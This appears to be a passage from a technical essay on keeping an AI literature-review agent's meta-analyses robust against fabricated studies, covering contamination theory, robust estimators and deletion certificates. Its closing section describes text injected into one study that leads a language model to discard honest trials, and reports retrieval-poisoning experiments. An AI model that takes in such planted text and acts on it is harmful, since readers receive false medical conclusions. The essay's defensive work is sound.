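Recommendations differ somewhat on what to do with an outlier that nobody can explain. Havranek and colleagues would omit it but report the results with and without it, and would choose the main analysis in advance. Noma and colleagues recommend checking the study's data, eligibility and risk of bias, then reporting results with and without the study if it remains eligible. Noma and colleagues' approach is safer for a review agent, because a reader may notice only the headline estimate.

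An agent should therefore publish the diagnostics and keep every eligible study in its main analysis unless evidence other than a study's own result discredits it. When a diagnostic flags a study, the agent should check that study's data and provenance. It should run the same check on the studies that most strongly support the conclusion, because those are the false ones in the tuned attack.

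## What does contamination theory guarantee when some studies are false?

Outlier checks look for false studies so that a reviewer can remove them, whereas robust statistics keeps every study and limits how far any of them can move the answer. The simplest robust estimate is the median, the middle value when the estimates are in order. Its guarantees hold whatever numbers the adversary reports, but they are weaker than might be expected from the common claim that it tolerates up to 50% contamination. They also no longer hold if the method relies on the studies' reported standard errors.

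### Two models of contamination

Most of the theory starts from a model that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964. Each study's result comes from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of honest results, Q is any distribution the adversary likes, and ε is the contamination fraction. P is usually a normal distribution, centred on the true average effect μ with standard deviation σ. In a meta-analysis, σ² is a study's sampling variance plus the heterogeneity, v + τ². So σ describes how widely single honest estimates scatter, and does not shrink as studies accumulate.

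Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes an adversary more powerful than Huber's. In the strong contamination model, the adversary sees all the honest results and then replaces any fraction ε of them with values of their choice. Huber's adversary can't see the results first or remove honest ones. Researchers are still working out how much these differences matter.

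Huber's model better describes an adversary who can only add studies. But a false study that pushes a genuine one off a search agent's list has in effect replaced it, so the strong contamination model is also relevant.

In Huber's model, the number of false studies is random. If each study has a 20% chance of being false (ε = 20%), a pool of three has about a 10% chance of containing at least two false studies, enough to control the median. An adversary with a fixed injection budget chooses how many false studies to add, so small reviews need a calculation for an exact number of false studies.

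### The median's largest bias

Suppose the adversary wants to raise the median as far as possible. The best strategy is to place every false study above it, and how far above makes no difference. Half of the pool then lies below the median M, and that half is entirely honest. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then

(1 − ε) × Φ((M − μ)/σ) = 1/2

M − μ = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

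In the strong model, the adversary also removes the lowest honest results. The median then rises to the (1/2 + ε) quantile of the original honest results, so the largest bias becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

| Contamination fraction ε | Largest bias, false studies added | Largest bias, honest studies replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.20 | 0.32σ | 0.52σ |
| 0.30 | 0.57σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.40 | 0.97σ | 1.28σ |
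| 0.45 | 1.34σ | 1.64σ |

In the ten-trial example, σ is 0.20, so false studies making up 20% of a large pool of such trials could raise the median by at most 0.064, but they could raise the mean by any amount.

Statisticians call this relationship between ε and the worst error the maximum bias curve. The breakdown point is the value of ε at which the curve becomes infinite, and it is 50% for the median. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, point out that the curve gives a more accurate picture of an estimator than its breakdown point, but researchers often neglect the curve because it is hard to derive. They also recall Huber's result that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any estimator that changes by c when c is added to every value.

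### Why more studies do not remove the bias

No formula can do better. Suppose the treatment has no effect in one world and an effect of d in another. In each world, the adversary adds false studies with results that would be more common in the other. If d is small enough, the mixture of honest and false studies has exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so no formula can tell them apart.

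Suppose two possible true effects differ by d, and false studies can make the observed results follow the same distribution in either case. Any estimator must then give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong by at least half of d. Collecting more studies doesn't help, because their results also follow the same distribution in both cases. For normal data, the largest such d is twice the median's maximum bias, so no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than that bias.

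When σ is 0.20 and ε is 20%, d is 0.127. A large literature with that much contamination can look the same whether the treatment is useless or has an effect of 0.127. If the treatment is useless, the false studies would also look ordinary. Their most common result would be about 0.27, close to the 0.30 that the three tuned studies report.

The best achievable error therefore has two parts, a sampling error that shrinks as studies accumulate and a bias that depends on ε. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017) proved in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that the median's squared error is of the order of σ² times the larger of 1/n and ε², where n is the number of studies and ε is below one fifth. They also proved that this is the minimax rate, meaning that no estimator can guarantee a worst-case error smaller by more than a constant factor. *Optimal estimation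 of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a bound for the median when ε is between one fifth and one half. This bound grows slowly at first and then without limit as ε approaches one half.

A number of false studies on the order of √n therefore does not worsen the rate, but this ignores a constant factor that matters in practice. With 100 studies, √n is 10, so ε is 10% and the median's largest bias is 0.14σ, about the same size as its standard error. With that bias, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 80% of the time.

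Adding more studies narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias. At ε = 20%, the largest bias an adversary can cause is 0.32σ. The median's standard error without contamination is about 0.40σ for 10 studies, 0.13σ for 100 and 0.04σ for 1,000. Beyond about 15 studies, the largest bias exceeds the standard error, and a very large review can report a narrow interval that excludes the true effect.

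The reviewer also has to assume a value for ε, because it can't be estimated from the data when Q could be anything (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015, *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*). A reviewer can calculate the median without knowing ε, but the size of the possible bias depends on ε.

### An exact guarantee for ten trials and three injections

For a fixed number of false studies, we can bound the median by counting. With ten honest trials and three injected ones, the median is the 7th of 13 values. If all three false values lie below the honest ones, the median is the 4th honest value. If all three lie above, it is the 7th honest value. The median must therefore lie between the 4th and 7th honest values, which are −0.05 and 0.05, whatever the adversary reports. This bound does not require a normal distribution or a large number of studies.

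The next table gives the largest shift for other numbers of false studies. In the last column, the adversary replaces the honest trials whose removal increases the shift most.

| False studies | Largest shift if added | Largest shift if they replace honest trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.15 | no limit |
| 7 | 0.20 | – |
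| 9 | 0.30 | – |
| 10 | no limit | – |

Adding a single study can't move this median, because the two middle honest results are both 0. False studies can move the median arbitrarily far only when there are at least as many of them as honest ones.

But an adversary seldom needs to move the estimate without limit. If doctors would use the treatment for an effect of 0.10, the adversary needs only to add four studies or replace two well-chosen honest trials. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines the threshold breakdown point as the smallest share of observations that an adversary must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. The ordinary breakdown point is the special case in which that amount is infinite. When the adversary replaces trials, the median of the ten trials has an ordinary breakdown point of 50% but a threshold breakdown point of 20% for a shift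 of 0.10.

The counting argument limits how far the contaminated median can be from the honest one, but the honest median also differs from the true effect by chance. A confidence interval based on ranks can allow for both. For ten honest trials, the interval from the 2nd to the 9th value contains the true effect about 98% of the time, if the trials are independent and each is equally likely to land above or below the true effect. Three false studies can push an honest value up by at most three places in the ranking, so the interval from the 2nd to the 12th of the 13 pooled values has at least the same coverage.

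With the tuned injection, this interval runs from −0.20 to 0.30 and gives no evidence of a benefit. An adversary could still use three extreme results to make its upper end very large, which would hide a real effect from anyone relying on the interval but would not create a false effect.

### The weighted median fails on the tuned injection

The median has drawbacks when every study is genuine. For normal data of equal precision, its standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's, which is like discarding over a third of the studies. It also gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as a trial of 5,000.

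In *The median and the mode as robust meta‐analysis estimators* (2020), Hartwig, Davey Smith and colleagues weight the median by inverse variance. Their estimate is roughly the value below which studies hold half of the total weight, interpolated between neighbouring results. It tolerates biased studies as long as they hold less than 50% of the weight, whatever their share of the studies. An adversary can control a false study's weight by choosing the variance it reports.

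The three tuned studies are 23% of the pool but carry 54.5% of the weight, so the weighted median is 0.30, the number the adversary chose, which is worse than the ordinary random-effects estimate of 0.117. The crude study carries only 28.6% of the weight and moves the weighted median to 0.10. But the single forged trial of about 4,400 people, which reports an effect of 0.07, carries 82% and moves it to about 0.07.

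Hartwig and colleagues also propose a weighted mode, which finds the value around which the most weight clusters. It can be right even when most studies are biased, as long as their results differ from one another. Coordinated forgeries break that condition. With Hartwig and colleagues' bandwidth rule, the tuned injection moves the mode to about 0.29.

The weighted median and weighted mode work well on the honest errors that Hartwig and colleagues designed them for. In 13 studies of how salt intake affects children's blood pressure, two outliers raised the weighted mean to 1.48 mmHg. The weighted median was 0.62 mmHg and the weighted mode 0.61 mmHg, close to the result the original reviewers found after removing the outliers.

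*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes a similar weakness outside meta-analysis. Several organisations each test a language model for bias between two demographic groups, then pool their counts without seeing one another's data. With 20 honest auditors, two adversaries could make an unfair model appear fair by reporting invented counts no larger than those of the biggest honest auditor. As in a meta-analysis, the other auditors could not check the sample size that a contributor claimed.

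### Other estimators designed for meta-analysis

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, replace the normal distribution with a t distribution, which has heavier tails and treats extreme results as less surprising. The model multiplies each study's random-effects weight by

(ν + 1) / (ν + δᵢ²)

where δᵢ is the study's distance from the pooled estimate, in units of √(vᵢ + τ²). The parameter ν (nu) sets how heavy the tails are. When ν is small, a distant study loses most of its weight, and when ν is very large the model becomes the ordinary random-effects one.

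Wang and colleagues give 1/(ν + 1) as an upper bound on the breakdown point. They require ν to be at least 1 and conclude that the breakdown point could be close to 50%. But the bound proves only that the method fails when the share of false studies exceeds it, and leaves open whether the method works below it. The model also estimates ν from the data, so a pool with no obvious outliers leads to a large ν and a low bound. At ν = 9, the bound is 10%.

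The model also treats each study's claimed variance as known. With ν fixed at 1, its most robust setting, the estimate is excellent for the crude injection, at about 0.01. For the tuned injection it is about 0.20, higher than either the fixed-effect or the random-effects mean, because the false studies pull the centre towards them and the model then gives less weight to the honest trials at the other end.

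Huber's own estimator, one of a family called M-estimators, is a compromise between the mean and the median. Each study's pull on the estimate grows with its distance from the estimate up to a limit, then stays constant. The best-known argument for this estimator is that it minimises the largest possible variance, but *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) points out that the contamination model behind this result makes sense only if the contamination is symmetric. That assumption fails when an adversary injects studies to push the estimate in one direction.

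*Moment-based Random-effects Meta-analysis Equipped with Huber's M-Estimation* (Hanada and Sugimoto, 2024) applies M-estimation to the heterogeneity estimate rather than to the pooled effect. This gives wider and more reliable confidence intervals when there are few studies and none are false, but it does not limit a false study's influence on the pooled effect.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest results and averages the rest. *Outliers in meta-analysis* (Baker, 2019) adapts it by letting the amount trimmed differ at the two ends. The method tries many combinations of trimming amounts and keeps the one whose estimate varies least across simulated resamples of the data. Baker calls the approach heuristic and does not prove a breakdown point.

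Choosing the least variable answer could help an adversary whose false studies are precise and agree with one another. In Baker's example of the magnesium trials, the method trimmed 78% at one end. This reduced a large apparent benefit to nothing, a result that agreed with the very large ISIS-4 trial. In another of Baker's examples, 64 studies of the cholesterol drug pravastatin, the method trimmed 99% and kept only the large effects from early studies, so the estimate rose from 29.5 to 35.4. Baker recommends the method as a sensitivity analysis.

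The next table compares the methods on the ten-trial example. Every method gives 0 on the honest trials alone. Huber's estimator here uses equal weights, a known σ of 0.20 and the usual limit of 1.345σ. The trimmed mean drops the three lowest and three highest results. In the last column, the adversary may choose any estimates and standard errors for the three false studies.

| Method | One crude study | Three tuned studies | Worst case, three false studies |
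|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect mean | 0.29 | 0.16 | no limit |
| Random-effects mean | 0.10 | 0.12 | no limit |
| Weighted median | 0.10 | 0.30 | no limit |
| Weighted mode | 0.00 | 0.29 | no limit |
| t-distribution model, ν = 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | no limit |
| Equal-weight mean | 0.09 | 0.07 | no limit |
| Huber's estimator, equal weights | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, equal weights | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
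| Median, equal weights | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the last three methods have a limit, because they don't use the studies' claimed precision and they restrict extreme results. A reviewer who wants to keep some weighting could cap the weights first, so that three false studies can't receive half of the total weight.

Methods that resist extreme results can also do worse than a simple average against moderate ones. On the tuned injection, Huber's estimator and the trimmed mean both do slightly worse because they reduce the influence of honest trials with low results. They are still safer overall, because extreme results can shift them only by a limited amount.

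### Most reviews have few studies

The minimax results describe how errors behave as studies accumulate but leave constant factors unspecified. Kamath's survey sets these factors aside but notes that they may matter in practice. They do matter in medicine, where few meta-analyses are large. Davey, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Characteristics of meta-analyses and their component studies*, examined all 22,453 meta-analyses with at least two studies in the January 2008 issue of Cochrane's database. The median number of studies was three, with an interquartile range of two to six.

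Later counts are only slightly higher. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* found a median of four studies per meta-analysis of primary outcomes in 2,512 reviews, using Cochrane data from July 2018. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* reports a median of eight, but only for the 8,703 meta-analyses that met its criteria, out of 132,197 with more than one study.

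If a review has three honest studies and the data are normal, one false study can raise the median by about 0.42σ on average. Two can raise it to the highest honest result, which is on average 0.85σ above the middle one, and three can move it without limit. Chance matters just as much in a review this small, since the median of three honest studies has a standard error of 0.67σ. Robust statistics can't make such a review reliable, and a reviewer would do better to check every study by hand.

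### Honest studies that differ

Heterogeneity increases σ, and the largest bias an adversary can cause is proportional to σ. If τ is 0.20 in trials with a standard error of 0.20, σ is 0.28 instead of 0.20, and the largest bias at ε = 20% rises from 0.064 to 0.090. This much heterogeneity is common. In the 8,703 meta-analyses just mentioned, the median I², roughly the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 56%. That makes σ about 1.5 times as large as it would be from chance alone.

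The guarantee also depends on the shape of the honest distribution. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), which studies a related estimator, gives a best achievable bias of order ε for normal data but √ε for data known only to have a finite variance. Ignoring constants, these biases are 0.10σ and 0.32σ at ε = 10%.

A treatment might work far better in a tenth of settings than in the rest. Honest studies from those settings would look exactly like false ones, and a method that ignored them would underestimate the average effect.

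Reviewers can seldom check which assumption applies. *The normality assumption on between-study random effects was questionable* tested Cochrane meta-analyses for normality and found it doubtful in a considerable number of them. It excluded meta-analyses with fewer than ten studies, and therefore most reviews, because the tests have too little power at that size.

When the honest distribution is skewed, the median also estimates something different from the mean. In the eight-trial example, the median is 0.35, compared with a fixed-effect mean of 0.28. Part of the gap arises because the median gives small trials, which show larger effects in that example, the same weight as large ones. Still, three false studies could lower the median only to 0.20, so they could not make the estimated benefit disappear.

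The auditing system built by Biswas and colleagues avoids discarding unusual but honest auditors by comparing each auditor's new reports with their earlier ones. An adversary who keeps adjusting their numbers to cancel out the honest reports becomes inconsistent. When 23% of auditors were adversaries, the system's average error stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, while standard robust methods had errors of up to 0.26. A study usually reports its main result only once, so a review agent can't copy this approach directly. The nearest equivalent might be to examine the same authors' other trials.

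### Using unequal trust

The models so far treat every study as equally likely to be false, but a reviewer often has reason to trust some studies more than others. For example, a trial whose raw data an independent team has examined deserves more trust than an unregistered preprint.

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each data point *i* its own known probability λᵢ of being false. For a single normally distributed quantity, they prove that the best achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor and in units of σ²,

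min over t of [1/N(t) + t²]

as long as this value is not too large. Here N(t) is the number of studies with λᵢ no greater than t. The method that achieves this rate is simple: choose a threshold t, discard every study above it, and apply a robust estimator such as the median to the rest. Raising the threshold brings in more studies, which reduces the sampling error 1/N(t), but it also raises the possible bias t².

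Suppose a review has 12 audited trials, each with a 2% chance of being false, and 12 unaudited ones. The audited trials alone give a total of 1/12 + 0.02², or 0.084. If the unaudited trials each have a 40% chance of being false, including them raises the total to 1/24 + 0.40², or 0.202, so the reviewer should leave them out. If the chance is only 5%, the total falls to 0.044 and they are worth including. The break-even point is about 20%.

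These figures are only a rough guide because the constant is unspecified, and they are least reliable in small reviews. With two audited and two unaudited trials, by the formula it would be better to include the unaudited ones even if nearly half of such trials were false, but two false studies out of four can move the median by any amount.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried giving less trusted data points smaller weights instead of applying a strict cut-off. This has the same theoretical guarantee and sometimes did better in their experiments on synthetic data. Unlike inverse-variance weights, such weights could depend on evidence outside a study's own report.

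The guarantee holds even if each probability is correct only to within a constant factor. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past performance, which makes sense for a hospital or sensor that sends data repeatedly. This works less well for a targeted attack, because the average rate of fraud is a poor guide to the rate on a single question.

The adversary may also try to get a false study into the most trusted group. If registration alone were enough to give a study a low λ, the adversary could register the false trial. The reviewer should therefore base λ on evidence that is hard to fake, such as raw data that an independent team has checked against hospital records.

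## Can a conclusion be certified against any few false studies?

A deletion certificate guarantees that a conclusion doesn't depend on a few false studies, even if the reviewer doesn't know which studies are false. A program removes every set of up to m studies in turn, pools the rest each time, and certifies the conclusion only if it holds in every case. For 13 studies and m = 3, this takes 378 analyses, including the one with nothing removed. The guarantee applies only if no more than m studies are false, and the certificate doesn't identify them.

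### Why the certificate works

Let F be the set of false studies, H the honest ones, and p the p-value of a test for benefit. The certificate requires

p(all studies except B) ≤ α, for every set B of at most m studies.

F contains at most m studies, so it is one of the sets B, and removing it leaves H. A certificate therefore requires p(H) ≤ α. If the treatment has no benefit, a valid test gives p(H) ≤ α with probability at most α, so the chance of a false certificate is at most α. Setting α to 0.025 matches the usual 95% confidence interval.

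p(H) doesn't depend on the adversary's numbers, so they can't raise this chance, even if the adversary chose them after seeing the honest results. The reviewer also needs no correction for running hundreds of tests, because every test has to succeed and such corrections guard against one lucky result among many.

The same argument gives a confidence interval. The reviewer computes a 95% interval for each deletion and takes the range that covers them all. One of these intervals uses only honest studies, so the combined range contains the true effect at least 95% of the time. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a related problem in genetics. It also shows that removing only sets of exactly m studies is enough, because a valid test remains valid if some honest studies are removed too. This reduces the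 378 analyses to 286.

The proof works for any list of sets that includes the false studies, so the reviewer doesn't have to choose sets by size. A reviewer worried about a serial fabricator could remove all the trials from one research group at a time, which would cover the seven starch trials by one investigator without setting m to 7.

### The r-value

For m = 1, the r-value already serves as a deletion certificate. *Quantifying replicability in systematic reviews* (Shenhav, Heller and Benjamini, 2015) defines it as the largest p-value obtained by leaving out each study in turn. If it is at most 0.05, the result stays significant whichever single study is removed.

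One example pools five trials of trastuzumab, a drug for a type of advanced breast cancer. Only one trial was significant by itself, and just barely. The pooled hazard ratio for death was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.94), and the r-value was 0.035, so the finding would survive if any one of the five trials were false.

A larger example pools 11 trials of taxane chemotherapy for early breast cancer. Three trials were significant individually, but the combined improvement in overall survival was highly significant. Shenhav and colleagues left out more and more trials, in the order that weakened the result most:

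| Trials left out | Largest p-value | End of the interval nearest 1 (no effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.00016 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.0023 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.0083 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 1.01 |

The result loses significance only after six trials are removed, so it is certified for m = 5, nearly half the pool. Readers can't easily check this because the forest plot printed with the example shows a different outcome, disease-free survival.

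The r-value is based on a partial-conjunction test, which *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) states for any number of studies. Showing that at least u of n studies have a positive effect requires a significant result from every subset of n − u + 1 studies. Setting u to m + 1 turns this into a deletion certificate. If at least m + 1 studies show an effect and at most m are false, at least one honest study must show it.

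Jaljuli and colleagues recommend a test that combines the studies' p-values without assuming a common effect. It can establish that the treatment worked in at least one honest study, but not that it works on average. The test is quick because the evidence is always weakest when the studies with the smallest p-values are removed, so a program only has to sort the p-values.

Many published findings can't be certified against even one false study (m = 1). Of 21 Cochrane reviews on breast cancer that Shenhav and colleagues examined, 13 had at least one significant main result that a single deletion could overturn. In the later study, 57 of 70 significant fixed-effect results had an r-value of at most 0.05. Even a meta-analysis of 17 studies lost significance when its authors omitted one trial, SYNTAX, yet they wrote that their sensitivity analyses "confirmed the solidity of the primary analysis".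 A review agent should therefore report the r-value, because a verbal summary of sensitivity analyses can be wrong.

### The tuned injection with m = 3

The tuned injection adds three false studies at 0.30 to the ten honest trials of a useless treatment. The reviewer sees 13 studies and sets m to 3. The table gives the most extreme results over all the deletions.

| Result | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
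| Median | 0 | 0.175 |
| Fixed-effect mean | 0 | 0.224 |
| 95% interval around the fixed-effect mean | −0.124 | 0.314 |

Dropping the three highest values gives the lowest median, and dropping the three lowest gives the highest. The lowest fixed-effect mean comes from dropping the three false studies. The highest comes from dropping the honest trials at −0.30, −0.20 and −0.15, which gives 106.25/475, or 0.224.

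The honest-only median and mean must lie within these ranges, and both are 0. The combined interval also includes 0, so the reviewer can't certify a benefit. No other choice of numbers would have helped the adversary, because the ten honest trials show no benefit and are always one of the subsets that must pass. The rank-based interval from the previous section, −0.20 to 0.30, is the same kind of certificate for the median.

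Kang and colleagues suggest a way to shorten the combined interval. Before using a subset, the reviewer tests whether its studies agree with one another, and discards the subset if they clearly don't. Splitting a 5% error allowance into 1% for this test and 4% for the intervals preserves the overall guarantee.

The agreement test helps a great deal against the crude injection, the single study with an effect of 1.0. With m = 1, the combined interval without the test runs from −0.12 to 0.44. Every subset that includes the crude study fails the test by a wide margin, so only the honest subset remains and the interval shrinks to −0.13 to 0.13. The test doesn't help against the tuned injection, because both subsets that set the ends of the interval pass. It also assumes that honest studies share one true effect. If their true effects differ, the test could discard the honest subset, and the guarantee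 would no longer hold.

### What the certificate assumes

Setting m too low by one can produce a false certificate. Suppose the adversary adds four copies of the forged trial of about 4,400 people, each with an effect of 0.07, and the reviewer sets m to 3. At least one copy remains after any three studies are deleted, and one is enough to make the pooled result significant, so the reviewer certifies a benefit that doesn't exist. An agent shouldn't call a conclusion "certified" without stating m. It would be better to report the largest m for which the conclusion holds, so readers can judge whether it is high enough.

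The honest studies must also be a fair sample. Suppose 30 honest trials of equal size test a useless treatment, and journals publish only the ten most favourable. If each published result equals its expected value, pooling the seven that remain after removing the best three still gives a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.1. The reviewer would certify a benefit for m = 3 although nobody fabricated anything. An adversary could create the same problem by pushing unfavourable honest studies off a search agent's list.

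Finally, the test must be valid for the few studies that remain. Shenhav and colleagues simulated random-effects meta-analyses of 3 to 20 studies with no average effect. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the usual test based on the normal distribution gave false positives up to 12% of the time, whereas a t-test on the studies' estimates did so about 5% of the time. A certificate based on the usual test would have the same weakness.

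The choice of test makes a large difference in the example of eight hypothetical trials with a real benefit. A fixed-effect test certifies the benefit for m = 4, because the least favourable four trials still give a z-score of 2.46. But the trials vary more than that test allows for. A t-test that weights them equally certifies the benefit only for m = 2. With three trials removed, the least favourable remaining set has estimates of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.70, and its t-statistic of 2.51 is below the 2.78 needed with five studies.

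### The cost when every study is honest

A certificate assumes that the most favourable studies could be false, even when they are genuine, so real benefits are harder to establish. The table shows the approximate chance of certifying a benefit when all 13 studies are genuine, each has a standard error of 0.20, and they share the same true effect. The row for m = 0 shows the results of an ordinary fixed-effect test.

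| m | True effect 0.15 | True effect 0.20 | True effect 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 | 56% | 85% | over 99% |
| 2 | 37% | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | 21% | 52% | 96% |

Some of the loss comes from having fewer studies, but most comes from always dropping the ones with the highest results. In this example, dropping the three highest of 13 results lowers the average by about 0.07. For a 50% chance of success with m = 3, the true effect must be about 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary test. A certificate is therefore most practical when the effect is large relative to the uncertainty in each study. It is of little use for the typical Cochrane meta-analysis of three studies, because m = 2 would require each study to be significant by itself.

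A failed certificate is not evidence that a treatment doesn't work. The studies may lack power, as Jaljuli and colleagues point out about the r-value. An adversary can also cause the failure: under random effects, the single study at −0.50 that hid the benefit in the eight-trial example would block a certificate too. To avoid being misled, a reviewer could check the combined interval, which still contains the true effect. If the interval is very wide, the question remains open.

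### Rules that assume most sources are valid

Geneticists have a less demanding approach for Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants to estimate whether, say, cholesterol causes heart disease. Each variant gives a separate estimate of the same effect. A variant is invalid if it affects the disease other than through cholesterol, and researchers often don't know which variants are invalid.

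*Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews two common assumptions. The majority rule requires more than half of the sources to be valid. The plurality rule requires only that the valid sources form the largest group that agrees on one value. Under either rule, a researcher with large enough samples can find the correct value without setting m, the limit on the number of false studies. A certificate needs that limit but doesn't require a majority of the studies to be valid.

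In one method based on the plurality rule, two sources vote for each other if their estimates are close enough for chance to explain the gap, and the method pools the sources with the most votes. In the tuned example, all 13 studies are close enough to one another that each gets 13 votes. The method therefore keeps the three false studies and returns the ordinary fixed-effect mean of 0.164. More generally, according to the review, methods that first select the valid sources can produce too many false positives when invalid sources look almost valid.

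Geneticists also use the weighted median. Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, note that one-sided errors can bias it in limited samples even when valid sources hold most of the weight. They propose reducing the weight of sources that lie far from the weighted mean. In the tuned example, this correction leaves the false studies at full weight but cuts the weight of the honest trial at −0.30 by 59%, and the estimate stays at 0.30.

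Wang, Wang and Miao (2021), in *A robust fusion-extraction procedure with summary statistics*, relax the majority rule. Their method first computes a median weighted by sample size, then estimates each source's bias and pools the sources that appear to have none. For a single effect, it requires

honest share > |share biased upwards − share biased downwards|,

where the shares are of all participants. Biases in opposite directions cancel, so an honest minority can be enough. When a study estimates several effects at once, the biases can point in many directions, and in one simulation the method worked with only 20% honest data.

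They argue that biases rarely all point the same way in practice. That is reasonable for honest errors, but an adversary with a goal would make all the biases point the same way, and the condition then becomes the majority rule again. The tuned studies claim a total of 1,200 participants and the honest trials have 1,000, so the condition fails and the initial median is 0.30. The guarantee also applies only as samples grow large and doesn't cover random-effects models.

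### Searching for the most influential set

Checking every deletion is easy for small reviews but soon becomes impractical. A review of 30 studies has about 142,500 sets of exactly five studies (m = 5), and a review of 100 has about 17 trillion sets of exactly ten (m = 10). Checking every set is infeasible for a dataset with thousands of rows, such as one where someone has inserted false records.

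Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, approximate the search. They calculate how much the result would change if each data point counted slightly less, rank the points by this influence, and add up the largest values. For a fixed-effect mean, the influence of study *i* is

ψᵢ = wᵢ(Yᵢ − M) / Σw

and removing a set lowers the mean by roughly the sum of its ψ values.

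One test of the method used a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight (standard error 5.88). Removing one household changed it to 0.40, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03. Such sensitivity can occur even when the model is correct. More data shrinks the standard error but not the effect of removing a fixed percentage of the data.

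An analyst can prove that a result is fragile by deleting the points the method suggests and rerunning the analysis. If the result survives, that doesn't prove it is robust, because the method may have missed a more damaging set. The approximation works best when the deleted share is small. In the tuned example, it correctly identifies the three false studies as the most influential set, but it predicts that removing them would lower the mean from 0.164 to 0.089, when the mean actually falls to 0. The error is large because those studies hold over half of the weight. A review agent could use this method to look for fragile results in large datasets, but for a dozen studies it should check every set.

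### The fragility index

Medical researchers often report a different measure, the fragility index. *Fragility Measures for Typical Cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the smallest number of patients whose outcomes must change to reverse a result's statistical significance. In the paper's example, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated patients have an event, and the p-value is 0.49. If seven of those 15 untreated patients had not had the event, the p-value would be 0.03 and the result would become statistically significant.

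The fragility index is useful for checking whether honest errors, such as a few misrecorded outcomes, could matter. It is of little use for assessing injected studies, because an adversary can invent hundreds of patients at once. A pooled result could have a high fragility index and still depend entirely on one large trial. Alexander and colleagues also propose a version based on typical patients, defined as the smallest number of patients for which more than half of all groups of that size could reverse the result if their outcomes changed. This version is easier to interpret but less relevant to attacks, because an adversary would pick the worst case.

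Researchers have extended the index to meta-analysis by changing one patient's outcome at a time, always choosing the change that weakens the result most. *Functional Benefit and Safety of Adjunctive Intra-Arterial Thrombolysis After Successful Endovascular Thrombectomy*, a meta-analysis of stroke treatment, notes that this stepwise search may not find the fewest changes that would reverse the result, because each change also alters the pooled effect and the heterogeneity. A program that deletes studies one at a time can fail in the same way, since the most damaging set of three studies need not include the most damaging single study. To certify a conclusion, a program therefore has to compare whole sets of studies.

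## Do guarantees hold when a language model reads and summarises the studies?

The guarantees for the median and for deletion certificates assume that adding a false study leaves the honest studies' numbers unchanged. This is true when a program pools a table of numbers, but it may not be when a language model reads all the studies in one prompt, because what the model extracts from one study can depend on the text of another. Having the model read each study separately and pooling the results with ordinary code restores the guarantees, as long as false studies can't influence which honest ones the agent finds and keeps.

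### How one text can change the reading of the others

Suppose a model reads the ten honest trials of a useless treatment together with the three tuned forgeries, which each report an effect of 0.30. One forgery also includes a claim that the three trials with the lowest results used a faulty outcome scale. If the model drops those trials as a result, the median of the remaining ten studies is 0.175 and their fixed-effect mean is 0.224. By the counting argument, adding three studies could move the median by at most 0.05, but here the adversary has also removed three honest trials.

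The statistical bounds require the value recorded for study *i* to depend only on that study's text:

Yᵢ = g(textᵢ)

When a model reads k studies together, the value becomes

Yᵢ = g(text₁, …, textₖ)

and one false text can alter all k values. The agents that repeated a README file's invented criticisms of genuine data made this kind of error.

Most experiments use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages and a language model answers a question from them. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted one false text among eight, and the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 61% to 26% on one set of factual questions. The false text often outweighed the other seven, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model misread those seven or preferred the false one.

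### Voting by separate readers

The main remedy comes from work on poisoned training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) set out to protect image classifiers from false training examples. They sort the examples into groups using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. They train one classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote on every new image.

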